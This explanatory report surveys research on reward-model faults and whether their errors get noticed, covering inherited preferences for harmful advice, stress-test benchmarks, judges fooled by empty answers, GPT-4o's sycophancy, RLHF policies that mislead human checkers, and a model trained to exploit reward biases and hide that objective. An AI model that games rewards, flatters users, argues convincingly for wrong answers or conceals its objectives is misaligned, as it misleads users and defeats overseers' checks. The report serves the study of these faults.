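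The inherited concept also seems narrower than harm in general, and may be closer to "plausible but irresponsible advice". On 800 pairs built around eight open-ended questions, the Llama reward model preferred the harmful response 17% of the time after training on the medical pairs and 37% after the financial ones, compared with 24% and 51% for Qwen. Llama did so most often on a question about the user's husband (69% and 90%) and almost never on one about historical figures (0% and 3%). The reversal seems to carry over best to questions that resemble requests for practical advice. Accuracy on the safety category of RewardBench 2 fell but did not reverse, which also fits a narrower concept.

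Because the data is synthetic, the reward models may have learned to prefer a reassuring tone rather than harm itself. The training and test pairs came from different language models, so the reward models can't just have learned one generator's style. Both sets still followed the same recipe, though, and the harmful responses tend to be more reassuring. The control suggests that tone matters, since training it to favour only politeness raised its preference for harmful medical advice from 0% to 22%, and to 40% when the researchers trained the whole network. But the control's preference for harm on the open-ended questions stayed near zero, and tone would need a much larger effect to explain averages of 86% to 97%.

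The experiment's main weakness is that it doesn't establish where the concept came from. The reward models' original preference training could have joined separate ideas of bad medical, legal and financial advice into a single feature. The language model results suggest an earlier origin, because supervised fine-tuning on one field also raised the probability of harmful responses in the others. But those models had already been instruction-tuned, so the concept may not come from pretraining. Repeating the test on reward models trained directly from pretrained models, with few preference labels, would show whether the reversal still spreads as far.

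If a reward model inherits the broad, well-organised concepts of a richer base model, correct labels in one field can improve its judgement in many others, but wrong labels can harm its judgement just as widely.

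## Stress tests, failures in use and whether errors get noticed

The Llama reward model that learned to prefer harmful advice still scored well on RewardBench 2. Researchers use tests that each target one kind of mistake to find faults that don't show up in an overall score. The results so far don't show larger reward models passing the tests for crude errors and failing only the tests for subtle ones, as we would expect if richer base models removed the crude errors and left the subtle ones.

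### Sound answers against plausible bad ones

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a flawed one. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the sound responses, GPT-5-mini rewrote each sound response to add one fault, and law students checked the results. The two versions have almost the same average length. The other 419 pairs come from the Chat Hard category of the original RewardBench.

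The faults fall into five groups. Some responses cite fake or unsupported authorities. Others skip a necessary reasoning step or put a legal burden on the wrong party. Sycophantic responses side with the user too readily or drop needed caveats. Off-topic responses answer a similar but different question. Responses in the last group use polished writing to cover a mistake.

The table shows how often eight reward models scored the sound response higher on the 967 pairs set aside for testing.

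| Reward model | Size | All pairs | False authority | Broken reasoning | Sycophancy | Off topic | Style over substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 57% | 74% | 83% | 52% | 76% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 90% | 66% | 63% | 52% | 79% |
| GRM on Llama 3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 55% | 84% | 65% | 89% | 80% |
| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 78% | 89% | 82% | 81% | 84% |
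| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 84% | 79% | 79% | 47% | 72% |
| FsfairX on Llama 3 | 8B | 71.8% | 81% | 79% | 74% | 54% | 76% |
| Skywork on Llama 3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 72% | 84% | 86% | 92% | 84% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 84% | 81% | 83% | 67% | 88% |

The two InternLM2 models give the cleanest comparison of size because they come from one developer's series. The larger has eleven times as many parameters and scored 10 points higher. But the training recipe matters about as much. The two 3B models start from Llama 3.2 but differ by 9 points, and the two 8B models start from neighbouring versions of Llama but differ by 12.

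The 20B model beats each of the two Skywork models built on Llama in six of the test's 13 subcategories, loses in five and ties in two. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that it does worse than them in most subcategories. Its average is lower than theirs because of the off-topic pairs, which make up almost a quarter of the test. Without those pairs, it would rank first of the eight models with about 84%, just ahead of the 3B Skywork model with 83%.

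The off-topic pairs are also a doubtful measure of how much model size contributes. They come from a public benchmark that developers have used to compare reward models since 2024, so some of the high scores could reflect tuning towards it. Also, nobody matched the responses for length, which can reveal the better answer, as it did in LLMBar's adversarial pairs.

Larger models were not better on every fault. The larger InternLM2 model was more accurate than the smaller one on sycophancy (83% versus 63%) but less accurate on false authority (84% versus 90%). When the flawed response differed only in lacking the sound response's caveats, one of the two 3B models built on Llama 3.2 chose the sound response 21% of the time and the other 76%. The smallest model chose it 71% of the time, more often than either 8B model. There are only about 70 test pairs of this kind, but the gap between the two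 3B models is far too large to be chance.

### Repairing the score without touching the base model

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove these faults by editing only the scalar head, a method they call HARVE. They first collect the training pairs in which a reward model wrongly prefers the flawed response. For each kind of fault, they average the differences between the internal states for the flawed and sound responses, which gives a direction that the head is rewarding by mistake. Then they subtract from the head the part that lies along these directions:

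new head = old head − α × (part of the old head along the fault directions)

Suppose the head is (3, 4) and the fault direction is (1, 0), using invented numbers. Each extra unit of the fault then raises a response's score by 3 points. Setting α to 1 changes the head to (0, 4), so the fault no longer affects the score. Setting α to 1.25 changes the head to (−0.75, 4), so each extra unit of the fault lowers the score by 0.75 points. Liu and colleagues tuned α separately for each reward model and always chose a value above 1, so the faults lower the score under the edited heads.

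They applied this to the three or four legal and policy faults that each model handled worst. Accuracy on those faults rose by 15 to 36 points, more than it did with further training on the same examples. The rest of the network was unchanged, so its internal states must already have contained the information needed to tell sound responses from flawed ones, even though the original scores did not reflect it.

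After the repair, accuracy on the other faults fell slightly in three of the eight models. Liu and colleagues also used RM-Bench to choose α, so the average gain of 2.4 points they report on that benchmark is probably slightly too high. Someone has to know about a fault and collect examples of it before they can edit it out.

### The same content in different words

A more basic test is whether a reward model keeps its preference when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the pairs in the original RewardBench in 28 ways, including paraphrasing them, adding typing errors, putting spaces around punctuation marks and wrapping the text in quotation marks. Some changes were more adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" to each line of a correct program and "# good" to each line of a faulty one. Nearly every change either applied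 equally to both responses or was one a careful reader would ignore, so the reward model should still have preferred the better response.

Wu and colleagues tested seven leading scalar reward models, with 3 to about 30 billion parameters, and three generative ones, with 8 or 70 billion. All ten lost accuracy when the benchmark was altered, and the larger models lost about as much as the smaller ones. Some adversarial changes pushed accuracy below 50%. The scalar model that came first on the original benchmark lost its lead on 18 of the 28 altered versions.

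Part of the problem is that in every mathematics pair in the RewardBench benchmark, the correct response gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so some of its apparent skill at mathematics was a preference for the boxed format.

The researchers then changed the training recipe while keeping the base model fixed. They trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings and added a penalty whenever a response and its paraphrase received different scores:

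loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

Altering the text of the Chat Hard pairs lowered the ordinary reward model's average accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%, and that of the model trained with the penalty from 66.4% to 57.7%. Training on paraphrases also helped with quite different changes, such as typing errors and distracting instructions. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, a language model acting as judge preferred the more robust model's choices in up to 59% of cases.

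The more robust model scored lower on the unaltered benchmark in all four categories, but higher on the altered text in every category except safety. A developer who chose between the two models by their RewardBench scores would have chosen the one that was worse at selecting responses.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

Some reward models have the easier task of checking whether a policy's response to a question matches a correct answer they are given. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that prompted language models often fail even at this. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with only phrases such as "Thought process:", and its judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, kept marking these responses correct.

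The researchers then gave many judges ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The next table shows the average share of these responses that each judge accepted across five sets of questions. The last column shows each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, an ordinary human-labelled test of the same task.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
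|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 verdicts | 1.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 near-empty responses added | 0.1% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with 20,000 near-empty responses added | 0.8% | 95.2% |

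In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate of accepting empty responses varied irregularly with model size. The 0.5B model accepted the fewest, but its judgments of ordinary responses barely matched people's. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5B to 3B, fell at 7B to 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. The 72B model was more accurate than the 7B model on ordinary responses but over five times as likely to accept an empty one.

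One possible reason is that a capable judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference answer, and accepts the response. Removing the question from the prompt would prevent this, and doing so cut the 72B model's acceptance rate from 88% to 0% on school mathematics and from 79% to 3% on harder problems. But on open-ended reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, so this can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues did not establish the cause. Asking the judges to reason in writing and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help either. It lowered the 72B model's overall rate to 51% but raised the 7B model's to 40%.

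Training had a much larger effect than size. Another team had trained a 7B model on 160,000 verdicts from the 72B model. The 72B model accepts two-thirds of the empty responses, but the 7B model accepted only 1.1%, presumably because the verdicts were on real attempts at the questions, where the fault rarely showed. Zhao and colleagues then took the opening sentence of 20,000 solutions, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find", and labelled each one as wrong. 7B and 32B models trained on these as well as the verdicts rejected nearly all the empty responses, although none of the ten used in the test had appeared in training.

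These results are for prompted judges from 2024 and 2025, most of them not trained for the task, so they don't apply directly to scalar reward models. They are still evidence against the idea that stronger models make only subtle mistakes. Anyone who read the responses would have seen at once that they were empty, but measuring accuracy on an ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem.

### Flattery that passed the tests

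Faults have also reached chatbot users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses.

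The update generally did well in automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

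The user trial was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among what it measures in such trials, and the same kind of rating was now part of the training reward, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well in the trial. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, and only they noticed anything wrong before release.

### A fondness for goblins

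A fault that involved no harmful content took much longer to trace. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, a safety researcher at OpenAI asked colleagues to check how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time. The habit grew over the following releases, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff found the source.

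ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", which called for playful language. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare training responses to the same task that did and did not mention the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the responses with creatures higher.

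The habit spread beyond the personality that had earned the reward. During training, mentions rose by almost the same proportion whether or not the prompt asked for the Nerdy style. OpenAI also used some of the model's responses as examples in later supervised training, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 used the words even more than its predecessor, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

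People found the problem without a failing test. Users complained about the model's manner, employees kept seeing the same odd words, and a simple word count could then confirm it. If a reward slightly favoured unsupported claims or unnecessary reassurances, these could spread through the same loop, but people would have no odd word to notice or count.

Neither case shows whether a richer base model makes such errors more or less common. OpenAI doesn't say which base models its reward signals used, or whether a reward signal built on a weaker or stronger base model would have made the same mistake with the same feedback. The cases show that particular faults can get past particular checks, but not how often this happens, because the public hears only about faults that somebody eventually noticed.

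### Measuring whether errors get harder to detect

The claim that richer base models make mistakes harder to notice is about a rate, so researchers could measure it. They would need responses whose true quality they know from a slow and independent check, such as an answer key or experts with plenty of time. A reward error is then a pair in which the reward model scores the worse response higher. The researchers would give these pairs to the kind of check that developers use in practice, for example people with three minutes per question, and calculate:

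share caught = reward errors that the check flags / all reward errors

Errors are getting harder to detect if this share falls as the base model improves while the preference data and the check stay the same. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a checker who rejected everything would catch every error. The pairs should include responses from a policy that has trained against the reward model, since errors on those responses are the ones that matter in use. Researchers could test a benchmark in a similar way, by counting how many reward models with a known serious fault it rejects.

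A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that more errors go unnoticed, because the total also depends on how many errors there are:

unnoticed errors = error rate × (1 − share caught)

In an invented example, a reward model is wrong on 20% of pairs and a check catches 70% of its errors, so unnoticed errors make up 6% of all pairs. If a stronger base model cuts the error rate to 8% but the share caught falls to 40%, unnoticed errors drop to 4.8% of pairs. If the share caught falls to 20% instead, they rise to 6.4%, more than with the weaker model. The judges that Hossain and colleagues compared resemble the 40% case, since the frontier models caught a smaller share of each other's errors than the small ones did but left far fewer unnoticed.

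### People checking a policy's answers

The best-known measurement with real people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compares policies before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, a policy built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy built on a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs.

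The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. A program received a reward if it passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

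After training, people accepted 6 to 14 percentage points more of the policy's answers, but the share that were correct hardly changed. People also caught fewer of the mistakes on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers caught before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% |
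| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. After training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained invented statistics or selective quotations that people found convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and in several cases passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also trained a probe to detect the wrong programs from the policy's internal states. The same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

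A detailed critique has since weakened the paper's main conclusion, that this happens under ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they reran the original set-up, the policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

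Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full story and switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. This time training raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

The switch to Llama 3.1 is the closest this dispute comes to testing a stronger base model, but it coincided with a new prompting method and several smaller fixes, and nobody separated their effects. The missing stories matter more to the question of inheritance. However much its base model learned in pretraining, a reward model can't check an answer against a story it wasn't given, so it can only score how the argument is presented.

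The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say cutting text short is common in training software, and withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long source. Their critics answer that the paper never mentions these choices and that a developer would treat them as bugs.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings and didn't rerun the study with people. It is therefore still true that the original policies' wrong answers became harder for people to catch. But the original measurements don't show much about how often this happens when the reward model and the policy have the information they need. The programming result is less in doubt, since Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of it. However,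 about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

### Auditing a model that exploits reward errors

Marks and colleagues tested a different kind of detection in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models wrongly favour, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

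Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating responses higher when they end with film recommendations or give numbers with needless decimal places. They then used DPO to train it to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited five others that they had left out of this stage. In a last round of training, it learned not to admit any of this when questioned.

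Before the last round, an automated questioner could usually get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, it almost never succeeded, even when it was given the objective in advance. Two indirect methods that had sometimes worked on the original model also failed. One was to have the model continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, which had produced a revealing answer in 11.4% of attempts on the original.

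Looking inside the network was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One of its features was active both when the altered model recommended films, added decimal places or exploited several other biases, and on the made-up documents that described those biases. The altered model had apparently connected these unrelated habits through a feature already present in the ordinary Llama model. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers didn't test whether an auditor who saw it would have worked out the objective.

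This model hid a single objective because its developers trained it to. Ordinary reward errors are not deliberately hidden, and auditors may find them more easily if they can see the training data and scores, as OpenAI's staff could with the goblins. People outside the company usually see only the responses, as did the team that failed.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Marks and colleagues compared base models of different strengths, so we can't tell from their results whether people catch a larger or smaller share of errors as base models improve. A direct test would build reward models from several base models of one family with the same preference data, train the same policy against each, and have the same group of people look for the resulting mistakes under the same time limit. Mathematics and programming would be the easiest places to start, because answer keys and thorough tests can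 establish which responses are wrong. For legal or medical advice, experts would need to do the slow, independent check, and the researchers would have to make sure the experts didn't miss the same mistakes as everyone else.
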